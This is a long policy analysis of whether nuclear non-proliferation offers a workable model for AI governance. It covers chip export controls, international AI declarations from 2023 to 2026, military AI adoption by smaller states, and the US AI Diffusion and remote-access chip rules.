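The lack of a clear threshold makes a restraint norm harder to write. The NPT can forbid non-nuclear members from acquiring a nuclear explosive because everyone knows roughly what one is. There is no similar agreement about when a state has acquired advanced AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves. The essay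 allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might create a clear threshold by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Plutonium made in 1960 still works, so a state that acquires a bomb can keep its deterrent by maintaining it. AI models become outdated quickly, so a smaller state that acquires one will soon need a newer one. Its supplier therefore keeps some influence that a seller of plutonium would lose on delivery.

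Restricting a technology does more harm when it has valuable civilian uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a country can have nuclear electricity without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. AI offers no equivalent compromise, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than they suggest, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But a country can import its fuel instead of running centrifuges, while it would be much harder for a modern economy to do without capable AI or the chips that run it.

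Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Companies spread the technology because they want customers. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that companies are also easier to discipline than states. Even a country with little AI of its own can fine Google, whereas no court can do much to a nuclear-armed government that breaks a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that this advantage might not last, because governments that notice how far they have fallen behind the companies may try to take control.

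Any limit that regulators set becomes outdated as the technology grows more efficient. Uranium enrichment has become more efficient too, and centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion plants did. But that change took decades, and a bomb still needs about as much material as it did before. In AI, if the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, it falls to an eighth in two years. A rule that covers only the largest training runs today would miss equally capable systems in 2028 unless regulators kept lowering the limit.

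A ministry that rents a closed AI model can lose it the same day if the supplier switches it off remotely. Nuclear power has no close parallel, because a country that loses its fuel supplier can usually run its reactors until the next refuelling, often a year or more away, and can store fuel in advance. Assurances of access therefore matter more for AI than for nuclear fuel, at least for states that rent.

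### The argument for controlling chips

People who build on the nuclear comparison mostly accept these differences. They argue that advanced chips still resemble fissile material closely enough for the comparison to be useful, because nobody can train a frontier model without very large numbers of them and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. For now, a government that wants to control chips can concentrate on a handful of firms in friendly countries, whereas controlling enrichment requires watching every country that might build centrifuges.

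*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of the most influential, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are a good point of control because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. According to Hatz, they also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

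Other papers have turned the idea into draft institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips. It treats the American export controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of such a regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft text for governments that want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and cites the NPT as a precedent for leaving inspection details to later agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the world powers began tracking every AI chip now, a secret data centre would become much less likely. The nuclear comparison cannot establish whether anyone could find the chips in practice.

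Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a more limited case. It considers only rules on AI development that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, because verification looks relatively tractable there, and it recommends updating the threshold as algorithms improve. In Hatz's summary, Baker thinks inspectors might reduce the verification problem to a level they have handled in nuclear arms control, provided governments develop the methods in advance.

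The case for controlling chips is much stronger for training AI systems than for running them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that building a system takes vastly more computing than running it, so far more actors could run a given system than could build one. A chip agreement might therefore keep smaller states from training a frontier model while leaving many of them able to run a published or stolen copy of one. Producing plutonium is the hard part of making a nuclear weapon, but plutonium can't be copied, so a recipient can hold only as much as someone has produced.

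### The argument against a non-proliferation framework

Horowitz and Kahn think the chip comparison fails as well. They describe the nuclear regime as in effect an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that nobody can get without them. To show that chips don't meet this condition, they cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's products into China. They also expect Chinese firms to learn to make comparable chips in time, and better algorithms to reduce how many chips a developer needs. Finally, they mention OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's worry that adding ever more computing might stop producing rapid breakthroughs, in which case the best chips would no longer be the constraint.

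The smuggling evidence is weaker than it looks, particularly for smaller states. Nuclear export controls leaked too, yet they still slowed Pakistan's bomb programme and raised its cost. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, while a frontier AI developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, plus the buildings and electricity to run them. A mid-sized country might well smuggle enough chips to run good models for its army, but it would find it much harder to build a frontier training programme this way.

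The essay also exaggerates how much nature helped the nuclear regime. It says that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. But uranium ore is fairly common. The ability to enrich it was scarce, and governments worked to keep it scarce. The IAEA's glossary describes the "trigger lists" that supplier states have used since the 1970s. A country that buys a listed item, such as equipment made specially for enrichment, must accept safeguards on the nuclear material involved. Fissile material became easy to withhold partly because sellers agreed to withhold the means of making it. Chips could likewise become easier or harder to withhold, depending on how strong the supply norm is.

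Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger argument about substitution. If open models that trail the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks, few states will need large stocks of restricted chips, and controlling those chips will prevent little of importance. Klyman and Piliero made a similar point in 2024, when many models one generation behind the best were already free to download. A chip agreement might still delay the spread of the most capable systems. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can give governments time, but think it is more useful to ask how governments use it.

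Klyman and Piliero would rather rely on bodies that set standards for widely held technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They would put norms of behaviour ahead of restricting access to the technology, and their precedents include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, and the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such norms are meant to limit what states do with AI, on the assumption that many will have it. However, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that the lack of a formal verification protocol in the Biological Weapons Convention permitted cases of non-compliance, and concludes that AI agreements will need robust verification too.

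Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that the differences between the two technologies can make the comparison useful by showing where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Failed nuclear policies can also be useful to study. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which nations would hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux, one of the researchers in her review, takes this as a warning that rivals won't regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

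Hatz disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn less than it first appears. She does not say that an AI agency should copy the IAEA, and she reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limitations. Horowitz and Kahn do not deny that nuclear history is instructive, but they object to spending political effort on an institution whose central instrument, control of a scarce input, they expect to fail. They and Hatz do disagree about how long advanced chips will stay scarce and how much a state loses without them. Both questions are empirical, and the answers may well differ between a state that wants a competitive frontier laboratory and one that wants a good translation system for its courts.

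### What a non-proliferation agreement for AI would require

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what governments could realistically agree on. They classify forms of control by who enforces them (professional bodies, states or international organisations) and by the stage at which they apply (development, spread or use). They compare historical precedents and each party's incentives, and do not rely on a mathematical model.

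Under the central option, called "NPT+", a small club of major powers would keep the most dangerous technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else for going without. The argument assumes that AI could shift the military balance and that states will compete for that advantage, so professional norms and national standards will not hold on their own. It also assumes that training will continue to need massive computing power, because otherwise the club would have little to control.

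On those assumptions, they find that only non-proliferation has a strong historical precedent as a multilateral arrangement for a powerful military technology. It lets the strongest states keep their advantage, and tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting activity within countries. Cheating also matters less, because a tenth nuclear power would change the balance far less than the first did. They know of no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing an important weapon that had no substitute. Even the IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear powers that belong to the NPT, it checks only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

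The paper does not conclude that NPT+ would work for AI. One condition for success is that other countries can enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the dangerous technology or its inputs. Governments will not tolerate the restrictions if ordinary economies need the same chips as frontier laboratories. Another condition is that the rewards of developing AI further eventually level off, as they did for nuclear arsenals once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate. If every improvement in AI still tempts the leaders to take risks, keeping others out will not make the leaders safe. According to the paper, it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a single international monopoly is the most feasible.

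Their account of how such regimes decay applies directly to smaller states. Excluded countries resent what they lose, but pressure also comes from inside the regime, from firms that want to sell and governments that want to favour their friends. This pressure grows as the danger seems to recede. On this view, a supply norm may weaken even if what smaller states want doesn't change. The proposed compensation would consist largely of access to AI through the owner's servers, which is the easiest thing for a supplier to withdraw. A state that gave up its own programme in return would therefore rely heavily on assurances of access.

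Two formal models cover parts of this bargain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state chooses how much safety to give up for better performance. The model varies what states know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. It also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Openness about capabilities can lower or raise the danger, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically to win. The danger also rises as the eventual loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's.

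That last result is a reason to care about smaller states even if they have no hope of winning, since a losing competitor can still cause the disaster. But it applies only to a state that is racing with a system powerful enough to be dangerous. Most smaller states are doing something much closer to downloading a published model to answer citizens' letters, and the result has little bearing on that.

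*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcement if both countries gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the prize for being first is high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes. For AI, a smaller state might give up training frontier models in return for help with medical or agricultural systems. It would have to judge whether the leader would keep sharing after the smaller state had let its own researchers leave.

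## AI norms from 2023 to 2026 and the responses of smaller states

No smaller state is known to have accepted a bargain of this kind for AI. Since 2023, governments have instead endorsed declarations, voted on United Nations resolutions and encouraged companies to make voluntary pledges. Nearly all of these texts concern how to develop, use or release AI responsibly. Very few include a request that a smaller state do without AI, so weakening these norms could have only a limited effect on what such a state acquires.

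| Declaration | Date | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military) | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley (civilian) | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (civilian) | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul (military) | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Paris (civilian) | February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
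| A Coruña (military) | February 2026 | 45 by mid-2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi (civilian) | February 2026 | 88, including organisations | Yes | Yes |

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the military series, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At its first summit, in The Hague, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to test military AI, train the people who operate it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025) lists the declaration among the Biden administration's projects that seem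 to have fizzled or lost priority under President Trump.

Support for the REAIM documents rose and then fell. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that the A Coruña declaration was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, concludes that the process lost half its participants. But governments can sign late, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. On that count, the number of signatories has fallen by a little over a quarter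 since the Seoul summit.

Some of the loss had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Most of the larger European states signed anyway, as did Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine, Pakistan and Kenya. India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list of signatories.

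Smaller states' support for AI norms has held up better at the United Nations. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 (UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, 2024). A similar resolution passed a year later by 167 to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States voted for the first resolution but against the second, objecting that the second might lead to a global governance regime (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

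Votes on autonomous weapons follow much the same pattern. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states backed a resolution on them in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Support fell slightly in 2025 but has almost returned to its 2023 level.

These resolutions do not oblige states to give anything up. Campaigners wanted a treaty that would, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate it. Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the convention on conventional weapons, whose member states decide by consensus. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that more than 95 states supported a treaty, while the United States and Russia reportedly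 opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. The conference gave its experts two more years and left open whether the result will be binding.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin find in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts on the subject grew in breadth and depth in 2025. The norm could still have weakened, because the United States, the strongest military power, withdrew its support while meetings and votes increased. Between December 2024 and February 2026 it went from endorsing texts on military AI to opposing or avoiding them, but most smaller states did not follow.

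### Civilian AI

The Bletchley summit took place a year after ChatGPT's release, when many governments were alarmed by the pace of progress. Its declaration warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they had set in advance. They included Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two Emirati organisations. This commitment was an actual restraint norm, and it covered developers in smaller states as well as in the United States and China.

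AI safety norms weakened in 2025. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Kraus finds the same change in the G7. Its leaders adopted a code of conduct in 2023 that covered testing for biological threats, but their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

Pressure for weaker norms also came from Europe. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. The French developer Mistral had raised €105 million that June, and one of its founders, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. France, a smaller state, had a promising developer before it wanted a weaker norm, which reverses the order of events in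 the claim under test.

The New Delhi declaration attracted more endorsers than any earlier summit text. ThePrint (2026) lists "democratising AI resources" and economic growth among the declaration's seven pillars, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that it contains no binding commitments. The United States could sign it without changing its policy. The number of endorsers is therefore a poor measure of a norm's strength, because governments sign more readily when a text requires less of them.

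The same month, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

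There were several moves toward stronger norms in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

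On 25 September, Washington had also announced a regular dialogue with Beijing and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. These steps may strengthen restraint among the companies and governments best able to build dangerous systems. No smaller state is a party to the accord or the channel, so neither changes what smaller states are allowed to build or buy.

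Despite the September agreements, the American representative at the UN Security Council firmly opposed global governance of AI that month, while China called for limits and close cooperation, CNews reported. On 25 November a UN committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions, while Kommersant reported 42.

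Russia's delegate said the draft called for giving developing countries wider access to AI and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. The Russian agency TASS reported that Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar voted for it. Insofar as they were voting on AI, they supported making it easier to obtain, but their votes may also reflect their views of Russia or of the UN's role. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

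### Laws in twenty jurisdictions

Some smaller states wrote their own rules during this period. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and nineteen jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including France, South Korea, the Emirates, Kenya and Peru. Five researchers searched official sources for rules published by 30 July 2026. They recorded each relevant provision separately to distinguish, for example, a strategy paper with one sentence on testing from a law with a full testing regime.

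The team looked for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions (with any means of detecting breaches), and reporting of serious incidents. It recorded a provision as absent only after completing a search and having an outside expert check the result. The paper is still a working draft, and the researchers used AI models to help extract provisions from much of the material.

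Sixteen of the twenty governments have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions are in binding law. The prohibitions target how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do. No jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Most of these governments use the vocabulary of AI safety but have little power over the companies that build the models.

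The mapping covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether governments legislated because international norms had weakened. Kraus helps with the timing, reporting that in the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability and Japan passed an act to promote AI research and use. South Korea has a law that some commentators call much friendlier to innovation than the EU's. These governments still regulated AI, but with more attention to growth.

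Chatham House argues that middle powers have become somewhat less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about their access to frontier technology. A government that fears losing access has reason not to antagonise its supplier or burden a local company that might replace it. If Chatham House is right, states will show less restraint as their access becomes less certain.

These findings do not cover military AI. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because governments often keep those rules secret, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems made only for military use. Evidence about military restraint therefore has to come from what states buy and use.

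### Who can adopt a new weapon

Michael Horowitz, who rejects the non-proliferation framework for AI, set out the broader adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The theory explains why some new ways of fighting spread widely while others stay with a few states. Horowitz considers how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it.

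The financial requirement depends on the unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational change is harder to measure. Horowitz looks at how much a force spends on experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task and how old it is, since an older organisation has more people with an interest in the existing routine. An air force whose generals are all former pilots may resist a weapon without a pilot.

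Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, and few navies have ever operated them well. Nuclear weapons also require a lot of money but less reorganisation, so on this theory rich states can adopt them fairly easily. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet several long-established armed groups never adopted it while newer ones did. A state that cannot adopt an innovation can look for an ally that has it, develop a way to counter it, or stay out of the competition.

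The theory's two main variables are money and organisation, not norms. Where those two account for who adopts a weapon and when, a change in norms can explain little more. For AI, the theory's predictions depend on the route a state takes. Renting or downloading a model is cheap, so the main obstacle would be reorganising work around it. Training a frontier model is so expensive that lack of money alone would stop most states.

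### Armed drones

In 2010 only the United States, Britain and Israel had large armed drones, which can circle for many hours and fire guided missiles. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that eighteen more countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, which entered the export market in 2011. After that year, authoritarian governments were more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones.

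Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, had agreed on a strong presumption against exporting unmanned craft able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The United States applied this supply norm to its larger drones and turned down requests from Jordan and other Arab partners. Several of them then bought drones from China, which was not a member. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted the rule so that it could sell slower drones more freely, partly because it was losing customers. All eighteen countries already had armed drones by then, so in this case the spread of the weapon helped to weaken the norm.

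Adoption-capacity theory explains part of this. Chinese and Turkish drones cost a few million dollars each, so countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia could afford them, and an air force could add a small squadron without changing much else. But the price mattered only once someone was willing to sell, and the theory explains less about sellers. The American refusals probably delayed some purchases by a few years. It is hard to tell how many, because before 2011 a refused buyer had few other suppliers.

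Buying drones also doesn't ensure that a country can use them well. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that the most advanced drones depend on communications, trained analysts and an industry that few countries have. Their warning applies less to bombing insurgents, which is what many buyers wanted drones for, than to fighting a well-defended enemy.

Türkiye's experience fits the claim about access assurance more closely. It asked for armed American drones, but Congress blocked the request. Turkish companies were already developing their own, and the refusal gave the government a further reason to back them. In 2021, after Azerbaijan had used Turkish drones against Armenian forces, Canada cancelled exports of the cameras they carried, and a Turkish company supplied a replacement. Türkiye has since sold its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, to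 about thirty countries. It was able to do this because a capable drone can use an ordinary small engine and electronics from many suppliers, whereas a frontier AI model needs chips that very few companies can make.

Small drones spread even more easily. Ukraine assembles them in enormous numbers, largely from civilian parts, and many cost a few hundred dollars. In 2024 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for them, the kind of reorganisation Horowitz's theory treats as decisive. Ukraine acted urgently because Russia had invaded, and no declaration on responsible AI had held it back before the invasion.

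### AI-assisted targeting

Targeting software sorts through intercepted calls, satellite images and other data and suggests people or places to attack. An officer is then supposed to check the suggestion. Public evidence is thin and comes mostly from journalists and from armies with reasons to exaggerate or deny. Anews cautions that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a given attack.

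Israel is the best-documented case among smaller states. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. Neither account suggests that Israel needed a frontier model, and both fit the theory's emphasis on organisation, because Israel already had large intelligence units and years of data on Gaza.

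Gupta mentions that India demonstrated AI-assisted targeting during its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but gives no detail about the system. She stresses that India's national AI programme had bought more than 38,000 graphics processors, all of them foreign. Ukraine has drones that can follow a target after losing contact with their operator, and it relies on foreign companies for some of its battlefield software. In both countries, the army could use AI without the state controlling the underlying technology.

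Weaker norms are unlikely to explain Israel's and India's reported use, given the dates. Israel's began in 2023, when the United States was still promoting its political declaration, and India's came seven months before the United States first voted against the UN resolution on military AI. India had also been one of only five states to oppose the autonomous weapons text of 2023, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). India had never accepted that norm, so the norm's decline could not have released India from it.

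States that accepted the norms are fielding such weapons too. Ukraine and Türkiye endorsed the A Coruña principles, which allow military AI under human responsibility. Türkiye abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 and 2025. Of the norms discussed here, only the limit on exporting large drones visibly kept a weapon from states that wanted it, and that limit stopped working once China began selling the drones.

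The declarations may still influence how an army uses the AI it already has. The usual test is whether a person approves each strike, but that approval can involve very little review. Israeli officers told +972 that they sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a target that Lavender had suggested, mainly to check that the target was a man.

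## United States chip export rules, January 2025 to November 2026

American export rules can stop a government from buying chips, which declarations on responsible AI can't do. The rules are the closest thing AI has to a legally binding norm on supply. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States published a worldwide rule, announced that it would not enforce it, and then replaced it with a narrower one. Each change made chips easier or harder for specific countries to get.

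### How Washington controls chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover American-made goods anywhere in the world and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but Nvidia designs them in California and TSMC's factories use American machines. BIS can therefore require a licence to ship these chips from Taiwan to Malaysia, just as it can for a shipment from the United States.

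The obligations still apply after the chip is delivered. A Malaysian company may need an American licence to sell a server to an Indonesian company (a "reexport") or to pass it to another Malaysian company (an "in-country transfer"). American officials have little direct power over a company in Malaysia, but BIS can add it to the Entity List, which cuts it off from further American technology. That is a serious threat to a data centre that will need newer chips within a few years.

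BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to more countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. Chip exports to only about 40 countries needed licences before the latest rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most smaller states could buy as many chips as they could afford.

### How the rules measure a chip

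The rules set their limits in total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and including it stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers.

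Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion operations per second for the fastest version of its H100 chip, using 16-bit numbers. It also advertises a figure twice as high that depends on skipping zeros, which the rules exclude. The 989 trillion figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the MacTOPS value is 494.5 and the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the chip does twice as many operations per second but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same.

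A chip is in the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per unit of chip area is also high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A January 2026 BIS rule gives the H200, which calculates at the same speed but has more memory, as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with the H100 figure.

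### The three tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

The top tier consisted of eighteen close allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could import chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. One condition was that they get permission before renting a company outside the group enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. A French data centre, for example, would have needed permission to rent that much to a Polish company.

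The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They remained under the existing strict controls.

All other countries were in the middle tier, and each had a limit on how much compute it could import. The default limit was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for these as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. A company that accepted American security requirements could apply for "validated" status and import far more.

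American and allied companies could also apply for a broader kind of validation that let them build data centres in many countries. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, they could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top tier of countries.

The rule also introduced the first American export control on the weights of AI models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, but exempted open-weight models. Customers abroad could still use closed models over the internet, so a ministry in a middle-tier country could have rented access to the newest American model. Storing a copy on a server in its own country would have required a licence or an exception.

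BIS wrote that the allocations would let middle-tier countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier", an official statement of how far the United States wanted the technology to spread. The allocations were less restrictive than that suggests, at least at first. A country that put its entire allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model at the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which is typical for large training runs. But the allocation covered three years and would normally have been divided among many buyers, and BIS expected the largest training runs to grow several times over each year.

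### Objections and the decision not to enforce it

The rule put seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, in the middle tier. Two members of the European Commission protested the day it came out, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's government also objected. Poland belongs to NATO and hosts American troops, yet it would have faced a limit that neutral Ireland would not. BIS had chosen the top tier based on whether a country had measures against diversion and a technology industry that would serve shared security interests, so an alliance alone wasn't enough.

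The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and said a replacement would follow. BIS had adopted the middle-tier countries' complaint. Kharon, a sanctions and export-control research company, quotes the agency as objecting to "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status".

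Since BIS never enforced the limits, they can't have reduced any country's supply of chips. The rule could still have affected middle-tier governments' trust in the United States, because it showed that Washington was willing to ration their chips. Its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. A government planning a large data centre in that period knew that the United States would sell it chips at the time, but didn't know what the replacement rule would require.

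### The rule of November 2026

The replacement rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the growth of the rental business to a gap in the 2023 rules. The rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, even through subsidiaries abroad, but did not clearly bar them from renting time on chips owned by others. Data centres in neighbouring countries met the demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Much of the computing power in those countries was therefore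 not meant for their own governments or companies, so chip imports are a poor measure of a smaller state's AI capability.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the total processing performance of all the chips involved, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that sites working together as one pool count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings. It also can't rent to a Singaporean customer that it knows is training models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the chip supplier must assume that a licence is required unless it can resolve the doubt.

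Data centres that already rent this much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing access to American chips. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese shopping site can keep renting capacity for its recommendations but not for a chatbot.

The embargoed countries include several smaller states, among them Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Cambodian company that wants to rent a large amount of computing capacity in Thailand now faces the same restriction as a Chinese one.

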